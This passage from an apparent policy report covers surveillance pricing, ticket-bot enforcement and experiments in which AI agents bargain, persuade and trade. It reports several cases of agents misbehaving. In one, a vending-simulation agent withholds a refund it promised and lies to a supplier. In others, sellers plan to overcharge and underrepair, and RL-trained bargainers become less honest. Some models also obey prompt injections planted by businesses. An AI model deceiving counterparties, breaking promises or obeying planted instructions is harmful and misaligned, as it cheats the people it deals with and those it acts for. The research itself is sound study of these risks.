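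Others want limits on the practice itself. Maryland's governor backed a ban for grocery shops in early 2026. That September, the Center for American Progress published *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, which urges the FTC to restrict harmful uses of personal data as well as require disclosure. A broad ban would have to exempt discounts that people want, but a retailer could then raise its normal price and offer personal discounts from it.

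Shopping agents could make the problem worse. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls them "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing" because people give them more data and more trust. A shopper who tells her agent to spend up to $250 has recorded the most she will pay. That limit is useful to sellers, so whether recording it hurts her depends on who else can read it.

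### Ticket bots and a law that authorities rarely used

Concert promoters often sell tickets for less than some fans would pay, so anyone who buys them first can resell them at a profit. Ticket sellers respond by limiting how many each customer can buy. Bots watch for the moment tickets go on sale, fill in the forms faster than a person can, and get around the limits by spreading their purchases over many accounts with different names, payment cards and internet addresses.

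In 2016 New York's attorney general reported that one broker had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden in a single minute, despite the seller's advertised limit of four. The same investigation found that, on average, more than half of the tickets to popular concerts never reached the general sale. Promoters kept them for insiders or sold them in advance to groups such as holders of a particular credit card. When a concert sold out within minutes, most of the seats may have been gone before the sale began, though a fan might blame bots for all of it.

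Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act that December. It prohibits getting around the controls ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits and, in many cases, reselling tickets obtained that way. The FTC and the states can sue to enforce the Act, but it gives fans no right to sue.

The FTC brought its first cases under the Act in January 2021, more than four years after it became law, against three New York brokers who had bought over 150,000 tickets. The penalties came to $31 million, but the brokers could not afford them and paid $3.7 million, or about $25 a ticket. The FTC brought no more cases under the Act until 2025, when President Trump ordered it to enforce the law rigorously.

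In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, under the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. The FTC alleged that the company had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in 14 months. For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets per person, it allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273. The company argued that the Act did not apply because it did not use bots. Despite its name, the Act covers getting around a purchase limit by any method, including manual purchases. That wording should help the FTC, because it can more easily prove how many accounts a broker controlled than what software was running years earlier.

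A month later the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster knew brokers were breaking its ticket limits and let them do so because it earns a fee on the first sale and another on the resale. According to the complaint, five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events, about 95 per event. Live Nation disputes the claims, but said in October 2025 that it would stop letting brokers have more than one account.

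The record suggests that a ban does little when the people who break it expect to keep the money. If a broker makes $20 on each ticket and has a one-in-20 chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $400 a ticket to make breaking the law unprofitable on average. The brokers in the 2021 cases paid a sixteenth of that. Imposing larger fines would not have helped, because those brokers could not pay the fines they already had.

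Better detection would help more, and the ticket platform is in the best position to provide it because it sees every account, card and address. But a platform that profits from resale may prefer not to look. A duty to do so changes that incentive. Another approach is to reduce brokers' profit. The British government, which banned ticket bots in 2018, announced in November 2025 that it would prohibit resale above the original price. Brokers could still sell above that price secretly, but not on the large resale websites where most buyers look.

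A ban on automated buying could also hurt ordinary fans. A fan who asks her AI agent to wait in the queue and buy two tickets uses much the same technology as a broker. A platform that blocks whatever looks automated will probably block her agent before the broker's, because she has no reason to disguise it. A limit on tickets per verified person avoids this, but it requires everyone to prove who they are.

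### Where the cause remains uncertain

The Instacart prices are easy to interpret because different people saw them at the same shop at the same time. Any difference had to come from the seller's system. Studies of rents and petrol have to estimate what prices would have been without the software, so they can overestimate or underestimate its effect. A simple comparison between buildings that use RealPage and other buildings could exaggerate the harm, because RealPage's customers tend to be large professional landlords who might have raised rents anyway. But if the other buildings raise their rents because RealPage's customers did, the comparison will miss part of the harm.

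The number of seats at an event is fixed, so ticket bots affect who gets them and at what price. When a bot buys a ticket, nobody can observe whether it would otherwise have gone to a fan at the original price or to a human broker who would have resold it for just as much. Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen studied resale at major rock concerts and found that it moved tickets to people who valued them more, but that the effort of buying early and the cost of reselling used up about a third of this gain. Their estimate covers all resale, so it does not isolate the effect of bots.

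The German study provides the strongest evidence that software itself raised prices, because margins rose only where every competitor had adopted it. It also raises a doubt about publishing prices, a popular remedy for information asymmetry. Drivers could compare every nearby station on their phones, but the same public data let the stations' software detect a price cut immediately. Publishing prices helps drivers find the cheapest station, but it may also have helped stations keep the cheapest price high. The study cannot separate the two effects.

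## Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other

Agents built on language models can haggle in plain English, whereas software that sets prices usually just posts a number. Researchers have had these agents bargain with each other in many thousands of simulated deals. The researchers choose the lowest price the seller should accept and the highest the buyer should pay, so they can calculate exactly how much of the gain each side won, which outsiders can hardly ever do in a real market.

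### A bargain over a bag of rice

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses a design typical of these experiments. A buyer and a seller negotiate over a kilogram of rice. The buyer could get it elsewhere for $2, and the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1, so they have $1 of gain to divide. In each round, both agents send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they have no deal after six rounds, both get nothing.

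Suppose the buyer opens at $1.20 and the seller at $1.90. They move to $1.40 and $1.70, and then the buyer offers $1.60 while the seller asks only $1.50. The offers have crossed, so they trade at $1.55. The seller's surplus share is

(*p* − *c*) / (*m* − *c*) = (1.55 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 55%,

where *p* is the price, *c* the seller's limit and *m* the buyer's limit. The buyer gets the other 45%.

Other experiments have the agents take turns, add terms such as delivery dates, or make delay costly. In most of them the opponent is another language model, so a good result may mean only that the opponent bargained badly. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building a simulated opponent whose limit, urgency and strategy they control. They put 13 models through the same 1,800 negotiations. The leading models closed nearly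 every deal that could benefit both sides but differed in how much of the gain they won. A firm that judged its agent by how many deals it closed would miss this difference and might prefer an agent that gives too much away.

### When one side has the better agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew what the item had cost. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the test, played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6%. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, raised the price by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller with one lowered it by 7% to 14%.

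The paper describes the second result as sellers earning up to 14% less, but their profit would fall by a larger percentage because their costs stay the same. If a car costs a dealer $16,000 and would normally sell for $20,000, selling it for 10% less halves the profit. The average price in the comparison was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly describe house sales.

Weak buyers probably lost less than weak sellers because both sides knew the retail price. A buyer who negotiated no discount would have paid only 6% or 7% more than the strong buyer, whereas a seller could be talked down much further. This suggests that a published price protects people with poor agents, at least where that price is reasonable.

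Some agents failed in ways that had little to do with the opponent's skill. The smallest Qwen model in the main test exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 3% for OpenAI's o3. Several older models told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the retail price. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less hard, and the average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between the lowest and highest budgets. A shopper who gives her agent a high budget may therefore pay more even if the seller never learns it.

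These models are old, and GPT-3.5 was already outdated at the time, so the gaps are weak evidence of how much agents differ today. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models in a wholesale market. The buyer, a retailer, knows whether demand for a product is high or low, but the seller does not. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. In one part of the study, flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with one another 1,440 times and reached agreement every time. The table gives the buyer's average share of the gain in these negotiations, along with the results when each model faced a copy of itself.

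| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

As a buyer, GPT-5.2 won 38% against a copy of itself and 66% against Qwen3-Max, so one model's results in the same role can differ by 28 percentage points depending on the opponent. The models' written reasoning suggests that this is because they bargain differently. Gemini typically opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the gain, GPT-5.2 tended to look for a fair split, and Qwen3-Max, as a seller, usually just added a small margin to its costs. An extreme opening achieves much more against an opponent that answers with a modest counteroffer than against one that makes an equally extreme demand.

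Liang and Xu rate Gemini the strongest of the three models because, as a buyer, it won an average of 67% from the other two companies' models. That average overstates Gemini's strength because one of its two sellers was Qwen3-Max, by far the worst seller. Qwen3-Max was also the best buyer, winning a larger share than the other two buyers against each seller in the table. These results don't support a single ranking of negotiators, and a firm that chose its agent by testing it as a buyer could find that the agent does much worse as a seller.

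Capability predicted the outcome better within one company's range of models. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Weaker models also accepted deals that lost them money, against their instructions. When models faced copies of themselves, this happened in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and in none of the three flagships'. A simple program that checks each contract for a loss before the agent signs would prevent most of this harm, but it would not help an agent that settles for a small profit when it could have made a large one.

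The choice of model mattered less than patience. Each agent's instructions stated how much value both sides would lose with every extra round. In the negotiations between companies, buyers won 81% of the gain when the seller lost more from delay and 46% when the buyer did. A firm can put a false figure for its own losses in its agent's instructions, so a dealer who urgently needs stock could have its agent bargain as though it were in no hurry. In the experiment, however, both agents knew how much each side would lose. A real counterparty would have to guess the dealer's losses, and might not believe what the agent claimed.

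### When one side knows more

Economic models of bargaining predict that a side that knows the other's limit will take most of the gain from a trade. For example, a seller who knows that a buyer will pay up to $2.60 can ask for $2.55 and refuse to lower the price.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the opposite in all five models they tested, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over ten cheap goods, 80 times for each combination of informed and uninformed agents. An informed agent knew both sides' limits, while an uninformed agent knew only the range containing the other side's limit. When only one agent was informed, the uninformed agent won more of the gain, taking 58% to 70% as the buyer and 62% to 68% as the seller.

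The opening offers explain much of this. Suppose the seller's limit for the rice is $1.80 and the buyer's is $2.60, so a price of $2.20 would split the gain evenly. The buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, and opens at $1.30. The seller knows that this offer is unrealistic but that a good deal is available, so it opens at a moderate $2.40 and keeps conceding. They settle at $2.05, which gives the uninformed buyer 69% of the gain. In the experiment, uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit about two-thirds of the time, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides were fully informed. Ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position, a kind of strength through weakness that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960.

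The informed agents did worse than their opponents even though they misled them. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. Another language model read the transcripts and scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true.

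The design may exaggerate the effect. The two ranges never overlapped, so an uninformed agent could be sure that a profitable deal existed and risked little by opening aggressively. In a real market, a buyer who offers $1.30 for something the seller values at $1.80 may lose the seller to another buyer.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion with a different kind of information. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, interior and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The obvious use of such a list is to trade concessions. For example, a seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior can offer it in return for a higher price.

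The agents read the list correctly and referred to it in their reasoning, but they seldom used it to trade concessions. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is the point of walking away and 1 is the ideal contract, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the buyer's gain is not. Sellers used the list to find out what would please the buyer, then conceded it without asking for anything in return. Those that gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price as those that did not. Requiring the agents to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer did not help. When both sides had lists, it raised the share of negotiations that failed from 13% to 20%.

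Final prices followed the first price named much more closely than how much either side cared about price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in older models. When a seller opened at $550 for a camera instead of $520, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid about $12 more on average.

Other results show that agents can sometimes exploit what they know. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, sellers that learned a buyer's budget based their next offer on it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a supplier increasing amounts of information about a purchaser. At first the supplier knew only its own costs. It then got a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, then confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, and finally the purchaser's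 exact limit. With all this information, the supplier won 56% of the gain in one version and 68% in another.

The results for the steps in between were erratic. The vague hint lowered the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other. In the second version, the two almost never reached a deal when the supplier knew that the purchaser was desperate but not how much it could pay. Plausibly, a supplier that knows the purchaser has nowhere else to go may hold out for more than the purchaser has. But Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times, so chance in a few conversations could have produced the whole pattern.

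### Would training for profit change the result?

AI companies train their models to be helpful and agreeable, and a habit of pleasing the other party would explain why informed sellers gave so much away. Models also tend to bargain towards an even split. In theory, the most impatient buyers in the wholesale experiment should have got about 13% of the gain, but they got 40%. The most patient buyers should have got 91% but got 71%.

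However, helpfulness cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not account for the misleading messages that informed agents sent. Liang and Xu also point out that if a common style of training caused the pattern, models from different companies should favour the same side, but Qwen models favoured buyers while OpenAI's slightly favoured sellers. The pattern may also reflect a lack of skill, since the models can work out what the other side wants and propose a sensible exchange but fail to carry a plan through several rounds of offers.

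Either way, the weakness could disappear if a firm trained its agent to make money. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried this on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a task repeatedly, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The score was the agent's own share of the gain, with no separate reward for lying.

After training, buyers that knew the seller's limit moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the gain. If the gain were $1, a price of $1.60 would fall to about $1.15. Trained sellers that knew the buyer's limit raised the price by 35% to 47% of the gain, and in one version the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The trained agents also became less honest, by as much as 0.7 points on the four-point scale for sellers. When two agents trained against each other,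 the seller gained at the buyer's expense and they closed fewer deals, which lost up to 14% of the possible gain.

When the agents could exchange only prices, the trained buyer's advantage almost vanished, so it must have depended on what the buyer wrote. Trained sellers still got high prices without messages, but in one test they closed only 2.5% of deals instead of 63%.

This is good evidence that an informed agent can learn to use what it knows, but it does not directly overturn the earlier result. Before training, Qwen3-8B was the only model in the study that did not favour the uninformed side, so training had no such weakness to remove. Nobody has yet published the same test on a leading model. A firm that bargains thousands of times a day has a strong reason to run it privately, and its customers would be unwise to assume that its agents will be as generous as untrained ones.

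### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

When a car makes a strange noise, the mechanic knows whether it needs a new engine or a new belt, but the owner may not. Even after the repair, she may be unable to tell whether she paid for work she did not need. Economists call such services *credence goods* because the buyer has to take the seller's word.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated this kind of market with GPT-5.1. Four sellers competed for four buyers, and each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A major repair cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a minor repair cost 2 and fixed only a small one. A working repair was worth 10 to the buyer. Buyers could also stay out of the market and keep 1.6.

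With no rules and only one round, the sellers planned to do the minor repair every time and charge for the major one, although they had no instruction to be selfish. The buyers stayed away, so the market collapsed much as Akerlof's market for used cars does. In another version, sellers were liable for the result and had to fix whatever problem the buyer had. Liability brought in all the buyers and recovered the whole gain from trade. The sellers still charged dishonestly, asking about 8 for either repair, which left the buyer with 2 of the average gain of 6.

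This result makes liability look easier to enforce than it is. The simulation prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, but a court can act only if someone notices the bad repair, thinks a claim is worth pursuing and proves it.

Erlei and Meub ran a longer version without liability, in which the same agents met for 16 rounds. Competition pushed prices down within the first few rounds and buyers returned, but the cheating continued. In cases with a big problem, default sellers planned to do too little almost 100% of the time, compared with 73% for human sellers in an earlier laboratory experiment with nearly the same rules. AI buyers chose mainly by price, and about three of them typically went to the same seller in each round, so a seller could win most of the market by charging low prices and cheating.

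Two remedies that work fairly well for people were unreliable here:

| What buyers could see | Human participants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Which repair the seller did | The market achieved 34% of the possible gain, up from 13% | With default sellers, the figure fell from 47% to 9% |
| Which seller had treated them badly before | Overcharging fell from 79% to 62% of cases | Buyers gained when sellers had default instructions and lost when sellers had orders to maximise their own profit |

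The first remedy failed partly because buyers did not think about the seller's costs. In one version, profit-seeking sellers charged about 3 for a minor repair and less than 6 for a major one, though a major repair cost them 6. A careful buyer could have worked out that these sellers would never do a major repair, because they would lose money on it, but the AI buyers bought anyway. In the test of reputation, buyers facing profit-seeking sellers earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise each seller and $160 when they could not. They would have earned $102 by not buying at all.

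Changing the seller's instructions did stop most of the cheating. When there were no rules, sellers told to care only about fairness, or only about the total payoff to both sides, left big problems unfixed in 2% to 6% of cases. But in the same market, the sellers told to be fair made no profit on average, and those told to care about the total payoff made a loss. A business normally writes its own agent's instructions, and it would have no reason to choose these unless a law or a platform required it.

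All of these results come from one model, GPT-5.1, with prompts that called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and told each agent to find a strategy. The model might behave differently if it were writing to a named customer about her brakes. Its treatment of an anonymous player is still relevant, because many agents will know little more about their counterparties than an account number and a price.

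### Fast replies, planted instructions and broken promises

In a marketplace with hundreds of agents, agents must also choose whom to deal with. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, in which 100 customer agents looked for restaurants and home repairs among 300 business agents. Customer agents tended to accept the first suitable proposal without waiting to compare it with others. Replying first gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Stock exchanges have rules that favour whoever arrives first, but this marketplace had none, so the advantage of speed came from the customer agents' own habits.

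The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate customers with invented awards, false claims of popularity and *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in a message in the hope that the agent will obey them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. GPT-4o and some smaller open models were so vulnerable to prompt injection that all their payments went to the manipulators. These models are now more than a year old, and developers have worked on the problem since. But differences in how well models resist manipulation matter, because someone using a cheap or outdated agent could lose the whole payment, while weak bargainers lose only a few percent on price.

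The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a year, ordering stock from suppliers by email and answering customers' complaints. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. Some of the model's methods were dishonest. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to send it, reasoning that every dollar counted. It also won discounts by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else.

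The model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it showed signs of recognising that it was in a simulation, so the result is a poor guide to how often such an agent would cheat real customers. But a shopkeeper could easily give an agent a similar instruction, such as to make as much money as possible, without thinking to add that it must send the refunds it promises.

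## Experiments with real people and real money

The agents in those simulations haggled over invented goods, but in December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade things that people owned. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes this week-long market among 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

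Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same employees and the same goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants did not know that the models differed. Only one copy's deals would be carried out, and Anthropic revealed which copy it was after participants had answered a survey. In that all-Opus market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

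### What the better model was worth

In the two mixed markets, people completed an average of 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is more than a fifth of the median price of $12, but a few expensive items can account for much of an average gap in dollars. The differences are 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, an employee's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

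Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more dramatic but less reliable, because less than half of it remains when Anthropic compares the same items. The rest probably comes from differences in what was for sale.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not clearly help. Items from sellers who gave such instructions sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, the company found no significant effect, though the market was so small that a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

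The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, trading cheap things with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice because he did not want his coworkers to think of him as a haggler. A dealer's agent would have more reason to exploit its advantage. Nobody lost money by having Haiku as their agent, because the only market whose trades counted used Opus throughout.

### Whether people with weaker agents noticed

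The survey asked participants to rate each deal's fairness on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also saw what they had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

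Twenty-eight people are too few to establish that. If 70% of all people preferred the better agent's results, a standard test on a sample this size would miss the preference almost half the time. A result of 17 to 11 is compatible with any true share between about 41% and 78%. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.2 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, and that difference could also be chance.

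Participants' rankings also don't show whether they noticed bad prices. Someone might prefer the Haiku result because it included a book she wanted, while knowing she had paid too much for it. But participants could compare four outcomes side by side, which nobody can do in an ordinary market. There, the owner of the folding bicycle would have seen one offer of $38 and had no reason to think another agent could have got $65.

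### Bargaining against an AI

Everyone in Project Deal had an agent, but many people will face one without their own. Firms were trying to automate negotiations with people before language models were good at negotiating. *Chatbot Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a 2021 trial in which Walmart used a scripted chatbot to negotiate with 89 suppliers in Canada. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%. The figures do not show what human buyers would have achieved.

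Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points, worth 40 yen each, with either another person or GPT-5.4. Participants knew which they were facing. One side made an offer, and the other could accept it or refuse and make a counteroffer. Delay made the points worth less. The responder's points lost 60% of their value after one refusal, so a proposer who cared only about money could have offered as little as 16 points.

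People offered an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to the AI. They accepted offers below 50 about equally often from the AI (86%) and from people (85%). GPT-5.4 bargained mildly, opening with an offer of exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat an AI than of what an agent built for profit could take from them.

Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang, in which people acting as retailers bought from AI suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people. The AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, without free conversation.

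A firm can also get better terms by changing its agent's manner. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which students or professional negotiators played suppliers and a ChatGPT-based chatbot played the buyer. A chatbot with competitive instructions won bigger discounts, better payment terms and quicker deals than one with collaborative instructions. But suppliers trusted the competitive chatbot less, were less satisfied and were less keen to deal with it again. In this case the side with the worse terms did react, although the suppliers may have disliked the chatbot's tone more than its price.

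A more capable agent can leave the other side better off. In Zhu, Thain and colleagues' *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with each colour worth a different amount to each player. They could use an AI that suggested trades, one that commented on their own proposals, or one that traded for them. When the AI traded for someone, players without its help gained 21.6% more than they otherwise would have, because it proposed good trades that people had missed. Such shared gains are most likely where the parties do not yet know how they could both benefit. They do not arise in a sale where only the price is in question, because any improvement in the price for one side comes at the other's expense.

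None of these experiments puts ordinary sellers against a leading model that a firm has trained to maximise profit. A field trial on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, should come closer to real trading. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* lists it as ongoing, with 2,000 contacts in which buyers, some with AI help, deal with real sellers.

### Persuading people to give and to buy

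A bargainer can also gain by changing what the other side wants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, without telling people which they were talking to. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI raised agreement by about 14 points, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and ordinary people by 4.7.

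In the last experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p, while Claude increased it by 21.3p.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, whereas the AI answered in under a second with 294. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The test imposed both limits at once, so it cannot separate the effect of speed from that of length.

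People were also poor at spotting false claims. Whether listeners felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The effects of persuasion faded, and about four and a half months later Hackenburg and colleagues could detect no difference in how much people gave from a new £1 bonus. This fading is somewhat reassuring about opinions but less so about sales, because a person who regrets a purchase after a few months has usually already paid.

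Shopping is closer to the dealings this report covers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to receive. They randomly selected a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored" and promoted those books in one of five ways. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed nothing. The table shows the average over everyone.

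| How the shop promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed them high in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade shoppers | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade shoppers without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The shoppers did not necessarily lose by this. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were no worse on average than the others, though a real sponsor might pay to promote a book that is more expensive or worse. When the researchers offered $1 in exchange for the chosen book, people persuaded by a chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else. After learning about the promotion, about 5 percentage points fewer of them kept it. The results show that an agent can redirect a purchase without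 most people realising.

### What disclosure changes

Telling people they are dealing with an AI makes them less generous to it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide points in groups of three, where any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned 18% less per round than those with the human label. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest from deals that left them out.

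This penalty also affects anyone who sends an agent, since the gap was about the same when the instructions said the AI was acting for a person. In the Osaka experiment, people offered no more when the AI's earnings could go to another participant, though they accepted 98% of its low offers. They knew only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so some may have accepted because they hoped to receive the AI's share.

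People also trust and cooperate less when they know an AI is involved. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found declines in fairness, trust and cooperation among 3,552 people playing two-player games. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people behave normally when they are unsure whether an AI is deciding. A firm that discloses that its agent is an AI may therefore get worse terms than a rival that does not, which gives it a reason not to disclose. A small seller who openly uses an agent would face the same disadvantage.

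Knowing that a chatbot is an AI protects people from its arguments much less than seeing its instructions does. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any notice, the chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points out of 100. With a prominent label of the kind EU law now requires, it moved them by 13.1 points. Nearly everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label told them little. A third group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them, and their views moved by 6.3 points.

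The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop had a weaker effect, even though they too revealed a commercial purpose. They reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The true reduction might be as much as 12 points, but even then the chatbot would have sold about twice as many sponsored books as the search page did. The labels may have had less effect because shoppers see them every day, while few people ever read a chatbot's orders to deceive them. A notice that discloses a chatbot's instructions also depends on the firm to report them truthfully.

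### Whether complaints would reveal the harm

Regulators often learn of bad practices from complaints, and firms that engage in them can lose customers as their reputation suffers. Neither check works if people don't know they have lost out. Project Deal is too small to show that people usually don't know, but the bookshop experiment offers better evidence. When the chatbot concealed its aim, 14.6% of shoppers reported some bias. Salvi and colleagues' figures imply that about 12% did so in the ordinary search, where promotion hardly affected what people bought, so a regulator counting complaints could barely have distinguished the two shops.

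Steering was easier to catch when the chatbot didn't try to hide it. In that case, 22% of people noticed, and most of those could name the books it had pushed. In a shop with a million customers, that would be more than enough people to alert a journalist or a regulator. Hiding the persuasion avoided much of this attention, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61% to 41%. A firm would have to decide how much profit to give up for secrecy, though better models may reduce that loss.

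Reputation should work best where people trade repeatedly. A supplier who dislikes a retailer's chatbot can ask for a human next time or raise its prices, but someone selling a bicycle before moving house will probably never meet the dealer again. Users also may not be good judges of their own agents. In the chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues, only the AI that traded for people significantly raised the group's total gains, but just 19% of people preferred it, while 44% preferred the AI that gave suggestions.

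Comparing prices for the same goods can reveal differences that individual customers miss. Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage because it had records of the same goods selling under both models. The Instacart volunteers found the different egg prices in much the same way. An outside investigator could send matched buyers to a dealer's agent, but would need the dealer's records to learn how the agent had treated past customers.

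## Chains of agents, multiple identities and companies without people

To compare how a dealer treated two sellers, an investigator has to know that both dealt with the same dealer, and a layered structure can make this very hard to find out. When agents pass a task along a chain, the person at the end may never learn who made the decision that cost her money. When one agent uses several accounts, she doesn't know how many parties she is dealing with. When the agent belongs to a company with little money and no visible owner, she may win in court and still get nothing.

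### How a freight booking loses its history

Suppose a bakery must send frozen cakes to a supermarket 600 miles away by Friday. The owner tells the bakery's AI agent to keep the cakes at −18°C and spend up to $1,500. The agent is an *orchestrator*, meaning it splits a job into parts and hands them to other agents. It asks a freight broker's agent to move "frozen cakes" by Friday for up to $1,500. The broker's agent asks a haulage company's agent for "refrigerated transport" at $1,200. That agent texts a self-employed driver, whose truck is set to 2°C, and offers him $900. The cakes arrive thawed, and the haulage company refuses to pay the driver.

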